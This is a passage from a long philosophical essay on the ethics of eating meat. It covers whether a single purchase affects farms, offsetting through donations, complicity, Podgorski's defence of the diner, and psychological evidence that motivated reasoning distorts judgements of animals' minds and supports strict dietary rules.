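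Most farmers do ignore small changes in price, as Budolfson says. McMullen and Halteman answer that in a competitive industry some producers are always close to giving up. Many American chicken growers have heavy debts and short contracts, and a fall in demand can leave them without a contract or with a longer wait for their next flock. The industry therefore responds, usually within about a year, because some farms close or stand empty, even though the others carry on as before. Long supply chains can also be more sensitive than short ones, because shops record each sale at the till and reorder automatically.

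Economists measure a whole market's response with cumulative elasticity, which is roughly how much output changes when demand changes by one unit. It is usually below one because when some people stop buying chicken, the price falls a little and others buy more. Isaacs and colleagues report an estimate of 0.76 for chicken from a book by the agricultural economists Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk, so if people gave up a million chickens, farmers would raise about 760,000 fewer. In *The Diner's Defence*, Podgorski uses a range from the same book, in which output changes by 0.68 to 0.76 pounds for each pound of change in demand for meat.

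These estimates describe large changes, while Budolfson's doubt is about a single purchase. Isaacs and colleagues give two arguments for applying the estimates to a single purchase. First, if a million purchases add 760,000 chickens, each adds 0.76 on average, so one purchase can add much less only if others add more. A shopper would need some reason to think that hers is one of those that add less. Second, a million extra chickens bought in a week is fewer than three for each American supermarket, and it would be strange if three more sales in her shop, or sales in distant towns, greatly changed the effect of her own purchase.

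Their second argument relies on the shopper's ignorance and does not assume that purchases have similar effects. She may know that Americans will eat between nine and ten billion chickens this year, but not whether they will eat 9.601 or 9.602 billion. Even if production rises in large and irregular jumps, she cannot tell whether total sales are near a jump, so she must average the effect of her purchase over all the possible totals. Suppose her uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten million birds. The probability that sales fall in any particular range of a million birds is then at most about 0.04. If a million extra purchases would cause at most two million extra birds, the expected effect of one purchase is at least 0.68 birds (0.76 − 0.04 × 2).

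The T-shirt case is different because Richard's customer knows that sales stay thousands short of the number that would make him print more. Some shoppers, such as an employee who has seen her shop's sales figures and ordering rules, may know as much about chicken, and the argument does not apply to them. Isaacs and colleagues also answer the point about long supply chains. They imagine shops sending orders by carrier pigeon and wholesalers by skywriting, with each method working one time in ten. A single purchase would then have only 1 per cent of its normal expected effect. But the same would be true of a million purchases, and we can see that large changes in demand do reach the farms.

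The replies seem stronger than the objection, but they show only that a purchase probably has about the average effect. They don't trace any particular purchase back to a farm. Norcross also defends the appeal to expected results in *The Impotence of the Causal Impotence Objection*, against critics who say the causes are too complicated.

### Does it matter if a vegan only delays a farm?

The philosopher Tristram McPherson raises a different worry in *The ethical basis for veganism*. If demand for chicken is growing steadily, a new vegan can at best delay construction of the industry's next farm, perhaps by a few minutes. If demand is falling, she can only bring a farm's closure forward by a similar amount of time. McPherson infers that the expected benefit to animals is probably very small.

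But a large farm raises a fair number of chickens in a few minutes. If, on Singer's invented figures, the number of people who eat chicken grows by 10,000 a year, the industry builds one more unit every year. A person who gives up chicken delays each new unit by a ten-thousandth of a year, or about 53 minutes. A unit that raises 100,000 birds a year will raise ten fewer because of the delay. The same happens with each year's new unit, so she spares ten birds a year, as in Singer's original calculation.

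### Which animals a change of diet affects

Norcross supposed that people who eat chicken eat 25 birds a year on average. If output falls by 0.76 of a chicken for each one a person stops buying, someone who gives up chicken spares about 19 birds a year (25 × 0.76). Isaacs and colleagues put a typical chicken's time on a factory farm at 40 days, so this prevents about 760 days of factory-farm life, or just over two years. At Podgorski's lower figure of 0.68, the totals are 17 birds and 680 days. Isaacs and colleagues add that even an effect of 0.25 would not justify buying chicken, because it would be like keeping each chicken on the farm for ten days instead of 40.

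This calculation assumes that she eats plants instead. If she gives up beef and eats more chicken, she may well do harm, because a steer provides far more meat than a chicken. Faunalytics' *Size Matters* gives the abstract of an article arguing that utilitarians have neglected this difference. The switch could also replace part of one tolerable life with several wretched ones, since a typical American beef cow, according to Podgorski, spends about seven months, half its life, grazing.

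Harvesting crops also kills animals. In 2003 Steven Davis argued that the diet that does least harm might include large grazing animals, and Matheny replied in defence of vegetarianism. Davis's argument doesn't justify eating factory-farmed chicken or pork, because those animals are fed crops, and a calorie of meat usually takes far more cropland than a calorie of plant food. It has some force for cattle that live entirely on grass, but to settle that case we would need to know how many animals die per meal rather than per field.

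The effect on wild animals is harder to judge. Matheny and Chan (2005), in *Human diets and animal welfare*, point out that some farm animals prevent a significant number of wild animals from existing, presumably by taking up land and food. They use this against people who defend meat because it creates happy animals. But if most small wild animals starve or die young, it might be better for fewer of them to exist, and grazing cattle would then do some good. A utilitarian has to take this possibility seriously, but nobody knows enough about the lives of mice and insects to say whether fewer would be better. This uncertainty makes the case against beef weaker than the case against chicken, where the harm on the farm is much clearer.

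### Giving money instead

Singer had called becoming a vegetarian the most practical and effective step a person could take for animals. In 1980 he withdrew this claim and allowed that people with a talent for publicity or lobbying might do more by campaigning than by changing their diet. Frey went further and recommended protesting against factory farms while continuing to eat meat, because he thought only the protest could make a difference. Singer replied that campaigners who eat meat are easy to dismiss. If someone objects to killing seals, critics will point out that she eats pigs and calves, and she cannot convincingly ask others to join a boycott that she ignores.

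McPherson gives an example that favours donating. Households in Upstream put their sewage in a river, and people in Downstream drink from it and fall ill. The river is so dirty that removing one household's sewage would help nobody. If a woman in Upstream can spend the same sum on a septic tank for herself or on water filters for Downstream, McPherson thinks she has much stronger reason to buy the filters. Likewise, if a vegan diet requires some sacrifice from a person and does animals very little good, she might do better to make an equal sacrifice in some other way.

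Some people conclude that they may eat meat if they pay to offset it. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that a charity spares one chicken from a factory farm for every dollar it receives. A man who eats 25 chickens a year adds about 19 to the farms, so donating $19 would offset them. A utilitarian will agree that this is better than eating the chickens and giving nothing, but the man would spare 38 if he gave the $19 and ate lentils instead. Offsetting is the best he can do only if giving up chicken would harm him more than it would help the birds, or would make him give less. A strict diet may leave some people less willing to give, though people may also believe this about themselves because it is convenient.

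The difference in impact between donating and avoiding animal products matters less than it seems, because people can usually do both. Campaigning for an hour means giving up an hour of rest, but a person has to eat something anyway. *Inefficacy, Inaction and Individual Responsibility*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that academics who defend buying meat would be responsible for harm they could prevent even if their purchases had no effect. It adds that their influence gives them a greater duty to speak against factory farming.

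### Buying is not killing

Regan, whose case for animal rights does not rest on consequences, held that it is wrong to buy the industry's products because the industry routinely violates animals' rights. But the shopper does not confine or kill the chicken, so she does not violate its rights herself, and Regan needs a further step to show that buying it is wrong. Budolfson (2015), in *Is It Wrong to Eat Meat from Factory Farms?*, argues that the inefficacy of a single purchase is a problem for Regan's kind of argument as well as Singer's. If one purchase makes no difference to a factory farm's revenue, it does not support the farm either.

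One way to fill the gap is to say that people who buy meat do wrong together, as the people of Upstream do, and that each does wrong by belonging to the group. McPherson notes that shoppers are not organised like a team or a family, so it is less clear that they can act wrongly as a group.

McPherson finds more promise in complicity, which he defines as knowingly and voluntarily filling a role that a wrongful plan requires. Suppose it is wrong to kill deer. If a reckless driver kills one and leaves it, a person who takes the venison benefits from a wrong but has no part in a plan. If a hunter kills a deer to sell it, his plan requires a buyer, and whoever buys the venison fills that role. McPherson thinks buying it is wrong even if the hunter would easily have found another customer.

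The complicity view explains why a defender of rights might eat roadkill but not buy chicken. Its defenders must also account for the length of the supply chain, since the shopper buys from a supermarket, not from the farm. The philosopher Ted Warfield argues that nobody in a complex economy can avoid some connection with factory farming, because even a phone bill helps pay employees who eat chicken. McMullen and Halteman calculate that $100 spent on a phone bill leads to about 1.6 cents of extra spending on meat and eggs. That is a good reply for a consequentialist, but a believer in complicity can reply more simply that the farmer's plan depends on people buying chickens and not on their paying for telephones.

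### Podgorski's defence of the diner

Podgorski accepts that buying meat can be expected to cause more animals to suffer, and grants for the sake of argument that animals have the same moral status as people. He still thinks the buyer may have a defence that the farmer lacks. A farmer who has bred a pig can choose whether to put it in a tiny cage, whereas the buyer's purchase leads to a pig that suffers but would not otherwise have existed. If the pig's life is worth living, it has a complaint against the farmer but not against the buyer, who could not have given it a better life.

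He tests this on a human case. In a shop, an infallible oracle tells you that buying a bar of chocolate will lead, through a complicated chain of events, to the birth of a boy called Theodore. His parents will abuse him and he will die young, but he will be glad to have lived. Podgorski thinks you may buy the chocolate. It would be wrong to buy it if Theodore were going to exist anyway and the purchase only added to his abuse.

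Buying pork differs from this example because the farmer cages the pig in order to sell the pork, and the diner pays him for it, whereas nobody abuses Theodore in order to sell chocolate. If the oracle said that the parents would have Theodore and mistreat him because you were paying them to, most people would refuse to pay. Podgorski accepts that eating meat may be wrong because of complicity, but he thinks such reasons are generally weaker than reasons not to cause harm.

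Utilitarians will divide over Podgorski's argument much as they did over replacement. Someone who holds the total view can agree that a pig with a life worth living is better than no pig, but will ask whether the diner could have bought meat from a better farm or done more good with the money. Podgorski is inclined to think the diner may choose either farm, which is hard to reconcile with Singer's view of Parfit's second woman.

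In practice the defence covers little of the meat people buy. It applies only to animals whose lives are worth living, and Podgorski says many common factory farming practices do not produce such lives. To him, the life of an American hen in a battery cage, with as little as 67 square inches of space, does not seem remotely worth living. The defence is most plausible for beef. He advises anyone who accepts his argument to find out how farms in their own country treat animals and to avoid meat from the most intensive ones.

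## Motivated reasoning about consequences, and whether strict rules guard against it

A diner who follows Podgorski's advice has to find out how farms in her country treat cattle and decide whether a steer's life was worth living. She has some freedom over what to believe on nearly every question a utilitarian must answer about her dinner, including how much the steer minded the feedlot, whether her purchase will affect any farm, and whether a donation will make up for it. If she wants to go on eating meat, she can settle each question in her own favour without telling herself anything she knows to be false.

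Psychologists use "motivated reasoning" to mean weighing evidence and arguments so as to reach the conclusion one wants. May and Kumar (2022), in *Harnessing Moral Psychology to Reduce Meat Consumption*, explain that people ask some questions and ignore others, attend to the evidence that suits them, and find justifications both before and after they decide. For example, a man who worries about his carbon footprint may reason that his electric car entitles him to as many transatlantic flights as he likes.

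Regan and Francione complained that utilitarian calculations about animals are too difficult, but bias is a different problem. A shopper who is merely ignorant will sometimes overestimate and sometimes underestimate the harm she does, so her mistakes will partly cancel out over a thousand meals. If she wants the meat, though, most of her mistakes will favour buying it and will accumulate.

### An objection to the theory, or a reason for rules

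Critics of utilitarianism object that if the case for animals rests on estimates, and people skew estimates to suit their appetites, then animals depend for their protection on the honesty of the people who want to eat them. This is a weak argument that utilitarianism is false. Suppose that surgeons who earn a fee for each operation tend to overrate how much operations help. We would conclude that they need guidelines, or a second opinion from someone who earns nothing from the operation, not that something other than the patient's health makes an operation worthwhile. In the same way, people's self-serving estimates about animals don't show that suffering is the wrong thing to count.

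The objection is stronger as a complaint about the guidance utilitarianism gives. We want a moral theory to help us act well, and people who apply utilitarianism when deciding what to eat may reliably misapply it. But a utilitarian can accept this and adopt a firm rule, as Hare, John and Sebo recommend. The complaint then applies only to utilitarians who tell us to calculate the consequences each time.

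### Sincere people who calculate badly

In his book *Suffering and Moral Responsibility*, the political theorist Jamie Mayerfeld argued for firm principles by imagining someone who wants to minimise the badness of all suffering and regards sound moral principles as mere rules of thumb. She will ignore a principle whenever she calculates that following it is unnecessary. But breaking it may also be in her interest, and "self-interest could distort her calculations, even when she calculated sincerely." She may fall into a pattern of breaking the principle, even when only keeping it would have prevented the worst suffering. Mayerfeld concluded that we would want her to feel strongly inhibited from breaking it.

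The agent's sincerity matters to his argument. She cannot see her bias, so she cannot cure it by deciding to be honest, and calculating more carefully may only produce a more elaborate version of the same mistake. For much the same reason, Hare wanted people to feel guilty about even considering breaking a rule.

Magnus Vinding's *Underappreciated consequentialist reasons to avoid consuming animal products* applies Mayerfeld's argument to meat. Vinding thinks we should be suspicious of convenient conclusions and hold stricter principles than a simple analysis of consequences would suggest. He also thinks that our calculations about animals are strongly biased, and not only by taste. In one American study, people judged vegetarians and vegans more harshly than atheists or homosexuals, and only drug addicts were judged more harshly still. Another study suggested that fear of this stigma is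 among the main reasons people don't want to give up meat. That fear gives people a motive to find the arguments for vegetarianism unconvincing, whether or not the arguments are good.

Vinding offers a test for consequentialists who prefer to decide case by case. Suppose a society routinely ate a certain group of human beings whose minds were like those of pigs. He thinks consequentialists in that society would see abstaining as part of the best course of action, and that few would call one person's abstention insignificant or say that other things were too important for it to be worth the trouble. He thinks they should say the same about pigs. The comparison isn't exact, because other people would grieve for the human victims and fear for themselves. But someone who wants a strict rule against eating these humans, while deciding case by case about pigs, should check that grief and fear explain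 the whole difference.

The argument doesn't depend on the version of consequentialism one holds. Vinding doubts that some beings' happiness can outweigh the extreme suffering of others, so he disagrees with John and Sebo's classical utilitarianism, but he agrees with them about rules.

### Rules with fewer parts to adjust

John and Sebo add that a complicated principle gives a person more places to make a convenient adjustment. Suppose the expected harm of buying a lamb chop is the product of five estimates: the chance that the purchase affects a farm, the number of lambs involved, how long they live there, how bad each day is, and how much a lamb can feel. Without any one estimate looking unreasonable, a shopper could take 10 per cent off each and end up with 59 per cent of the true harm (0.9⁵), or take 20 per cent off each and end up with 33 per cent.

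A rule against eating animals requires far fewer judgments than a calculation of consequences. People can still bend the rule, for instance by deciding that fish don't count, but a friend would probably notice that, whereas nobody else sees a shopper's estimate of how much a lamb can feel.

However, John and Sebo admit that whoever chooses the rule may pick a convenient one and then invent consequentialist grounds for it. They say they cannot fully deal with this problem, and promise only to treat their own analysis with some scepticism. Hare's demi-vegetarianism is an obvious candidate for this kind of reasoning, since he already ate little meat and it let him go on eating a little. But John and Sebo opposed animal farming, so a rule against eating animals was convenient for them too.

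Choosing a rule about eating meat has some advantages over choosing a meal. A person can do it when she isn't hungry, take months over it, and ask people who have nothing to gain from her answer. She can also ask which rule she would want a stranger with her weaknesses to follow. These precautions reduce the bias, but they will not make a lifelong meat-eater neutral.

### Experiments on meat and animal minds

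Most people like animals and also eat them, a conflict that psychologists call the meat paradox. Brock Bastian and his colleagues suspected that people ease the conflict by thinking that the animals they eat have less of a mind. *Don't Mind Meat?* (Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues, 2012) reports three studies of students at a large Australian university.

In the first study, 71 students rated 32 animals, from houseflies to gorillas, on ten mental capacities such as fear, pain, memory and planning. The 63 students who were not vegetarian were less willing to eat the animals they credited with more of a mind (a correlation of −0.42, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 none), and thought it more wrong to eat them (0.80). This result alone doesn't show bias. People may choose to eat prawns rather than gorillas because they believe, quite possibly correctly, that prawns have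 simpler minds.

Next, 66 meat-eating students looked at pictures of a cow and a sheep in a field. They read that one would move to other paddocks to graze, and that an abattoir would kill and butcher the other for supermarkets. On a scale from one to seven, they rated the grazing animal's mental capacities at 4.30 on average and those of the animal bound for the abattoir at 4.08. Every student rated the grazing animal first, so the order alone might explain the drop. But 57 vegetarians who did the same task gave almost identical ratings, 5.06 and 5.07, though they were a rather different group, recruited near a vegetarian restaurant.

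The last experiment comes closest to the diner's situation. Eight of the 128 students left because they didn't want to eat meat. The others rated the mind of a cow or a sheep, and later wrote an essay about how meat gets from the farm to the supermarket. Some of them expected to taste roast beef or lamb afterwards, and the rest expected to taste apples. The food sat in front of them as they wrote. Before anyone ate, the students rated the other animal. Those who expected apples hardly changed their ratings (4.40 to 4.38), but those who expected meat lowered theirs from 4.31 to 4.03. Students who lowered their ratings more also reported slightly fewer bad feelings.

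All these students had agreed to eat meat if asked, and all had just thought about where it comes from. They differed only in what they expected to eat next. A person's next meal doesn't change how much a sheep feels, so at least some of these ratings must have been wrong. Utilitarians need ratings of this kind for their calculations.

Eating meat may have a similar effect to expecting to eat it. In *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status* (2010), Steve Loughnan, Nick Haslam and Bastian asked people to eat either dried beef or dried nuts and then to judge a cow. On a seven-point scale of how much the cow deserved moral treatment, the average was 5.57 after beef and 6.08 after nuts, according to John and Sebo. The people who had eaten beef also felt less obliged to show concern for animals in general.

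### Thinking of an animal as food

People may take an animal's suffering less seriously even when they have nothing to gain from doing so. In *The effect of categorization as food on the perceived moral standing of animals*, Bratanova, Loughnan and Bastian (2011) told 80 Americans about a tree kangaroo in Papua New Guinea, a country none of them had visited. One of four groups read only that the animal was common and bred quickly. A second also read that storms often knock it out of trees and kill it. A third read that local people hunt and eat it, and the fourth read that local people don't hunt it but collect and eat the ones that storms have killed.

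Participants who read that people eat the kangaroo thought it would suffer less if harmed. Whether people hunted the animal or only collected dead ones made no significant difference, and death in a storm did not lower the ratings unless people ate the body. Lower ratings for suffering were associated with less moral concern, although the direct difference in moral concern between the food and non-food groups could have been due to chance.

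Since none of the participants ate tree kangaroos or knew anyone who did, Bratanova and colleagues concluded that motivated reasoning was not needed to explain the result. They think that when people categorise an animal as food, they attend to its flavour and tenderness and overlook its capacity to suffer. This suggests that people won't escape bias by changing only their own diets, because they will still live among others who treat animals as food. It supports John and Sebo's worry about the attitudes of a whole society. It also bears on Singer's willingness to eat a lamb killed by a car, which is much like collecting a kangaroo after a storm. If reading about such a meal makes people think an animal suffers less, eating one might do so too, though the experiment did not test this.

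Other experiments tested how the presentation of meat affects empathy for the animal. John and Sebo describe five studies by Jonas Kunst and Sigrid Hohle (2016), who found that people felt less empathy for an animal when its meat was more processed, when a roast pig had no head, and when an advertisement for meat showed no live animal. Empathy was also lower when a text referred to "harvesting" animals rather than killing them, or when a menu offered "beef" or "pork" rather than "cow" or "pig". In several of the studies, these changes also made people more willing to choose meat over a vegetarian dish. When a meal doesn't remind diners of the animal, they can avoid thinking about its suffering without having to underestimate it.

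### How well the results have held up

Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, repeated the first two of Bastian's studies online with American meat-eaters, after submitting their plan to reviewers. Among the 959 people analysed, the correlation between the mind they attributed to an animal and their willingness to eat it was −0.45, nearly the same as in the original. People again attributed less mind to an animal bound for the abattoir than to one that was not, with ratings of 4.66 and 4.81. The standardised effect was 0.30, somewhat smaller than the original 0.40 but much more precisely measured.

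The replication succeeded, with some limits. Participants again rated the grazing animal first. The correlation also nearly disappeared when Jacobs and colleagues compared people instead of animals. People who credited animals in general with more of a mind were only very slightly less willing to eat them (−0.06). Jacobs and colleagues also mention that another team, which used mostly mammals and birds, found no link between mind and edibility.

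They did not attempt the roast-meat experiment, which is the best evidence that appetite affects people's judgements. The entry *Don't Mind Meat?* in FORRT's replication database lists theirs as the only replication so far. *Meating of the Minds* (Tan, Bastian and Smillie, 2024) reports that extensions of the original work have found broadly similar results. Its own two studies, of 355 and 251 people, examined which traits and beliefs predict how strongly a person denies animals' minds, since a keen meat-eater might do this more than someone who worries about animal welfare.

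British researchers tried to test whether people play down animals' minds to protect their good opinion of themselves. If so, people should do it less after something has boosted that opinion. In two experiments with about 250 meat-eaters each, people who had received such a boost judged eating animals to be more wrong. A third experiment, with 719 people, found no such effect. The finding that people rate food animals' minds lower seems fairly secure, but this explanation for it is less so.

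### How large the bias is

The measured effects are small. Students who expected to eat meat lowered their ratings by 0.28 points on a scale that starts at one, about 8 per cent of the distance to the bottom (0.28 ÷ 3.31). Suppose a diner lowers her estimate of a factory-farmed chicken's suffering by 8 per cent. In the earlier example, each meal would then have to be enough better than a vegetarian one to make up for about 4.8 days of that suffering instead of 5.25, and she should still refuse the chicken. These ratings are not measurements of suffering, but a bias of this size could decide only a very close case.

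Bastian and colleagues suggest that the effect may build up over a lifetime, so that a person who has eaten many animals comes to see them as having little mental life. Consistent with this, Bagus, Thiede and colleagues found in *The association between eating behaviour and moral views on animals* that adolescents who eat meat come to accept it more and to give more weight to species. Bagus and colleagues think these adolescents are bringing their moral views into line with their diet, but they might also just be learning what most adults around them believe.

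People make much larger errors about farms. May and Kumar cite a 2017 survey in which more than half of Americans agreed that most farmed animals are treated well, and three quarters said they usually buy products from humanely treated animals. Since about 99 per cent of American livestock live on factory farms, most of these shoppers must be mistaken about what they buy.

It is hard to say how much of this is wishful thinking. A shopper may avoid finding out how chickens live because she would rather not know, or she may trust a picture of a green field on the packet. The difference matters less for choosing a rule than for deciding how to help her. A rule to eat only animals that lived well will fail in either case, because she will apply it to the wrong chickens, while a rule against eating animals will protect her from both kinds of mistake. An honest label might do as much good as a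 strict rule if she is only ignorant, but she won't read it if she prefers not to know.

### Whether people keep strict rules better

A strict rule can guard against bias only if people follow it. In 2015 the psychologist Hank Rothgerber compared vegetarians with conscientious omnivores. According to John and Sebo, the omnivores were less likely to see their diet as something they had to follow. They reported breaking it more often and feeling less guilty when they did, and they were less disgusted by factory-farmed meat. These differences held whether people had chosen their diet for ethical or health reasons.

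Delon notes that the omnivores also seemed to find their diet harder to follow, even though they have more to choose from. A vegetarian at a restaurant needs to know only whether a dish contains meat, while a conscientious omnivore needs to know which farm the meat came from and how the animals were treated there. She often cannot find out, and hosts may think her rude for asking. Delon takes this difficulty as evidence that people struggle to follow complicated rules.

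Rothgerber's comparison relied on self-reports. John and Sebo point out that this probably hides some failures, because people who wrongly believe that a restaurant buys from good farms will report that they kept to their diet. If so, the real gap between the groups may be wider. But the people in each group had chosen their own diets. Someone who is already strict with herself may be more likely to become a vegetarian, and might have kept to the looser diet just as faithfully. Researchers would have to assign people to diets at random and follow them for years to separate the effect of the rule from differences between the people who choose each diet.

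Such a comparison also excludes lapsed vegetarians from the vegetarian group, so their failures do not count against the diet. May and Kumar report a 2014 survey by the research organisation Faunalytics, which found that about 84 per cent of vegetarians and vegans eventually return to eating meat. The greatest difficulty people mentioned was that their diet made them stick out from the crowd. People motivated only by health were more likely to lapse, which suggests that moral reasons help people to persist.

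The figure looks bad for strict rules, but we also need to know how well people keep to looser ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people become vegetarians, and that 84 of them give up after a year while the other 16 continue for ten years. Together they go without meat for 244 years (84 + 160). Another 100 people decide to halve the meat they eat. If half of them give up after a year and the rest continue for ten, they manage 550 years on half the meat, which is equivalent to 275 years without any. Halving does better in this example, but it would do worse if more than about 57 of the 100 halvers gave up after a year. Neither Rothgerber's comparison nor the Faunalytics survey measured how many people abandon the looser diet and when.

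The example also assumes that people who lapse eat as much meat as before, but many might not. A former vegetarian who now eats chicken twice a week has broken her rule and counts as a failure in May and Kumar's figure, but she may still spare more animals than a neighbour who has never tried vegetarianism.

May and Kumar think that many vegetarians lapse because they were never securely convinced. These vegetarians accept the argument against eating meat for a while, but later find doubts and excuses that weaken it. If so, lapsing can be a case of motivated reasoning. A rule against eating meat stops a vegetarian from reconsidering the question at every meal, but it cannot stop her from reconsidering it once, years later, and deciding that her health requires some meat.

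### Following a rule and persuading others to follow it

Researchers comparing rules by their effects must also ask how many people will adopt each one. A rule can be excellent for the few who keep it and still put off almost everyone who hears about it. Vinding thinks it would be hypocritical not to follow a norm that we recommend to others, and that consequentialists have good reasons to show high integrity. This gives advocates of a strict rule a reason to live by it, but it does not follow that they must recommend the rule they follow to everyone. For example, a recovering alcoholic who never drinks is not a hypocrite for advising his friends to drink less.

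Several experiments show that people can change what others eat. In one that May and Kumar describe, Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer randomly assigned more than 1,300 philosophy students to study an argument for either vegetarianism or giving to charity. Those who studied the argument for vegetarianism bought about 7 per cent less meat in the dining hall over the following weeks. The effect was modest, but philosophy classes rarely change what students eat.

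Gregg Sparkman and Gregory Walton (2017) tested messages about eating less meat on more than 300 people queuing at a Stanford University café. Some read that 30 per cent of Americans were trying to eat less meat. Others read that this was a recent change, which suggested a growing trend. In the second group 34 per cent ordered a meatless lunch, against 17 per cent in the first group. People seem to have been influenced by how they thought other people's behaviour was changing.

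The largest effect came from an experiment that did not require any moral effort from participants. At three conferences in Denmark, researchers varied the default lunch. Fewer than 10 per cent of guests registered for the vegetarian lunch when the default contained meat, but nearly 90 per cent kept it when it was the default, although they could switch by ticking a box. If motivated reasoning mainly served to defend a love of meat, one would expect many more guests to have switched. May and Kumar think that guests took the default as a sign of what their colleagues would eat.

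None of these experiments compared an appeal to eat less meat with an appeal to give it up entirely, so they cannot settle the dispute between Delon and the defenders of demi-vegetarianism. An appeal to halve meat consumption does as much good as an appeal to give up meat if twice as many people follow it for as long. A fair test would therefore measure what everyone who heard each message, including those who ignored it, was eating a year later. It would also have to count chickens and cattle separately, because someone who replaces beef with chicken may cause more suffering.

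Messages can also backfire. May and Kumar describe three studies by Matthew Feinberg and colleagues in which people learned about the suffering of farmed animals. In one, meat-eaters watched videos over a month. Some came to see eating meat as more of a moral issue, many did not change, and others came to see it as less of one. Campaigns that make people defensive about eating meat may leave them more attached to it.

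### Vegetarians have motives too

The argument about bias tends to come from people who oppose eating meat, and a meat-eater can fairly ask whether they have applied it to themselves. Someone who has given up a food she loved, annoyed her family and joined a campaign has reason to hope that animals suffer a great deal and that her purchases matter. Jacobs and colleagues suggest that vegetarians and vegans may be motivated to attribute more mind to farmed animals in order to recognise the moral standing of animals that others exploit. Buttlar and Pauer (2026), in *Disentangling the meat paradox*, argue that inner conflict over meat may persist even after people change their diet, in which case giving up meat does not make a person a neutral judge.

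The experiments don't show whether vegetarians or meat-eaters judge animals' minds more accurately. In Bastian's study, vegetarians rated the grazing animal's mind about three quarters of a point higher than meat-eaters did, and the mind of the animal bound for slaughter about a full point higher, but no one knows the correct rating for a sheep. An irrelevant fact influenced the students who lowered their ratings when they saw roast lamb, but their new ratings might still have been closer to the truth if they had overrated sheep to begin with.

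May and Kumar think some motives make people reason better. In their example of a murder trial, some jurors want it to end so they can go home, while the defendant's mother wants to clear her son. The mother is biased, but her compassion may make her follow every lead and question every assumption. Feminist scientists who wanted to combat sexism noticed that medical researchers had often left women out of their studies. Concern for animals might similarly lead someone to look into what happens on farms, while someone who wants to eat dinner undisturbed has a reason not to.

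The comparison gives us a reason to listen to people who care about animals, but not to take their word for what they find. The mother may find a witness everyone else missed, but she may also refuse to believe a confession. We need to check what motivated people discover in ways that don't depend on their motives. Marian Stamp Dawkins's tests of whether hens will peck a button to get out of a cage are useful for this because the wishes of farmers and campaigners don't affect whether a hen pecks.

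The two kinds of bias also have different consequences. A vegetarian who exaggerates the suffering of factory-farmed chickens misses some pleasant meals, while a meat-eater who plays it down helps to put birds through weeks of misery. When we cannot tell who is more biased, this is a good reason to prefer the vegetarian's mistake. The reason is weaker for animals on good farms, at least on the total view. If Hare was right that it is good to bring happy cattle into existence, a vegetarian who persuades people to stop buying their meat prevents some happy lives, so her mistake could be serious too.

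### Bias in theories of rights

Defenders of the rights view can say that their view requires less estimation. Someone who accepts Francione's view can refuse eggs without knowing how the hens lived, so she has no estimate to adjust in her own favour. This is a real advantage over case-by-case calculation, but a utilitarian who follows a strict rule against animal products gains it too, because it comes from the firmness of the rule, whatever the reasons for adopting it.

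Theories of rights also leave some questions open, which people can answer to suit themselves. Regan gave rights to every subject-of-a-life. Whether a fish qualifies depends on what we think of its mind, and Bastian and colleagues found that appetite affects people's judgement of animals' minds. A slightly lower estimate of a cow's mind makes no difference to a follower of Regan, since a cow is well above the line. For a trout or a prawn, the same small change could remove all protection, whereas a utilitarian would only give the animal's pain a little less weight. People already credit chickens, fish and insects with less of a mind than other animals, and they kill fish and chickens in by far the greatest numbers.

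Many rules also make an exception for what is necessary. Singer's simple principle allows people to kill animals for food if they must do so to survive, and Varner's forbids killing them "unnecessarily." Rights theorists who forbid harming an animal without a special justification, or who accept threshold rights, have to decide what justification is sufficient. People who want to eat meat may be too quick to judge it necessary. May and Kumar report that when Jared Piazza and colleagues asked American students to justify eating meat, they most often said it was natural or necessary, though most of them could presumably have eaten well without it.

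John and Sebo try to narrow the exception by allowing it only in cases that might also justify suspending a human right. A person who thinks she needs meat can then ask whether her need would entitle her to take something as important from another human, and she will usually find that it wouldn't. Rights theorists can use the same test, which has the advantage of covering the cases that Francione found difficult, such as medicines that companies have tested on animals. But a woman whose child is ill has a far stronger motive to believe that an experiment was necessary than any diner has to believe that she needs meat, and under a theory of rights with a threshold, she must judge how much is at stake.

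## Whether a rule justified by its effects protects animals well enough

If a utilitarian accepts the case for strict rules and stops eating animals altogether, a cow is as safe from her as from any follower of Regan. But she refuses the meat because of the effects of eating it, and those effects could change. She also has to keep obeying a rule that she regards as a means to good results.

### Protecting a cow for the sake of other animals

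A farmer gives a cow a good life, kills her painlessly and raises an equally happy cow in her place. On the total view, which John and Sebo adopt, the second cow's welfare makes up for what the first one loses. They still forbid eating her, because people who eat animals come to think less of them and treat other animals worse. Critics accept this verdict but object that if killing the cow is wrong, the reason must have something to do with her.

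According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, utilitarians think an animal's survival matters only because the animal is a vessel for good experiences. Even for humans, they do not think killing is wrong merely because it ends a life. This is close to Regan's complaint that utilitarianism values the liquid and not the cup that holds it, and adopting a strict rule doesn't answer that complaint.

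Kant thought that we should treat animals well only because of how this affects human beings. Sebo (2005), in *A Critique of the Kantian Theory of Indirect Moral Duties to Animals*, rejected this view and argued that Kant's own principles imply direct duties to animals. His later work with John brings back indirect duties only in the case of killing a happy cow whose replacement makes up for her death. In their theory a cow's pain counts against hurting her, whatever its effect on anyone else, and much of the harm from bad attitudes falls on other animals.

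That cow would lose her protection if eating her stopped affecting people's attitudes. John and Sebo advise all of us to assume that we are biased, but psychologists might one day develop a good test for the bias. Someone who passed it could then eat the cow, as far as this argument goes, even though nothing about the cow had changed.

Varner doubts that Singer can rely on such effects. Berkey reports that Varner points to Singer's defence of euthanasia for terminally ill patients, in which Singer argues that we can keep a sharp line between these patients and everyone else. Varner thinks this is at least in tension with Singer's claim that people who kill animals for food come to see them as objects. Singer could answer that a doctor gains nothing from ending a patient's life, while a diner gets a meal and so has a reason to widen the range of permitted killing. This reply is plausible,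 but it makes the cow's safety depend on another guess about psychology.

A utilitarian can reply that every moral theory makes an animal's protection depend on some fact. Regan's theory, for example, would give no clear reason to protect cows if they turned out to have no desires, memories or feelings. But that discovery would show that cows had less to lose. Under utilitarianism, protection can also weaken because of a change in what diners want or feel, which does not reduce what a cow loses.

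Her better reply is that very few of her other conclusions would change. If people could eat meat without caring less about animals, she would still condemn factory farms, because the suffering there counts directly. She would lose only her objection to painlessly killing happy animals that farmers replace, and only if she holds the total view. Višak, who holds the prior-existence view, can say that the farmer harms the first cow without benefiting any other animal, and this reason does concern the cow. The objection is therefore more of a problem for the total view than for rules justified by their effects.

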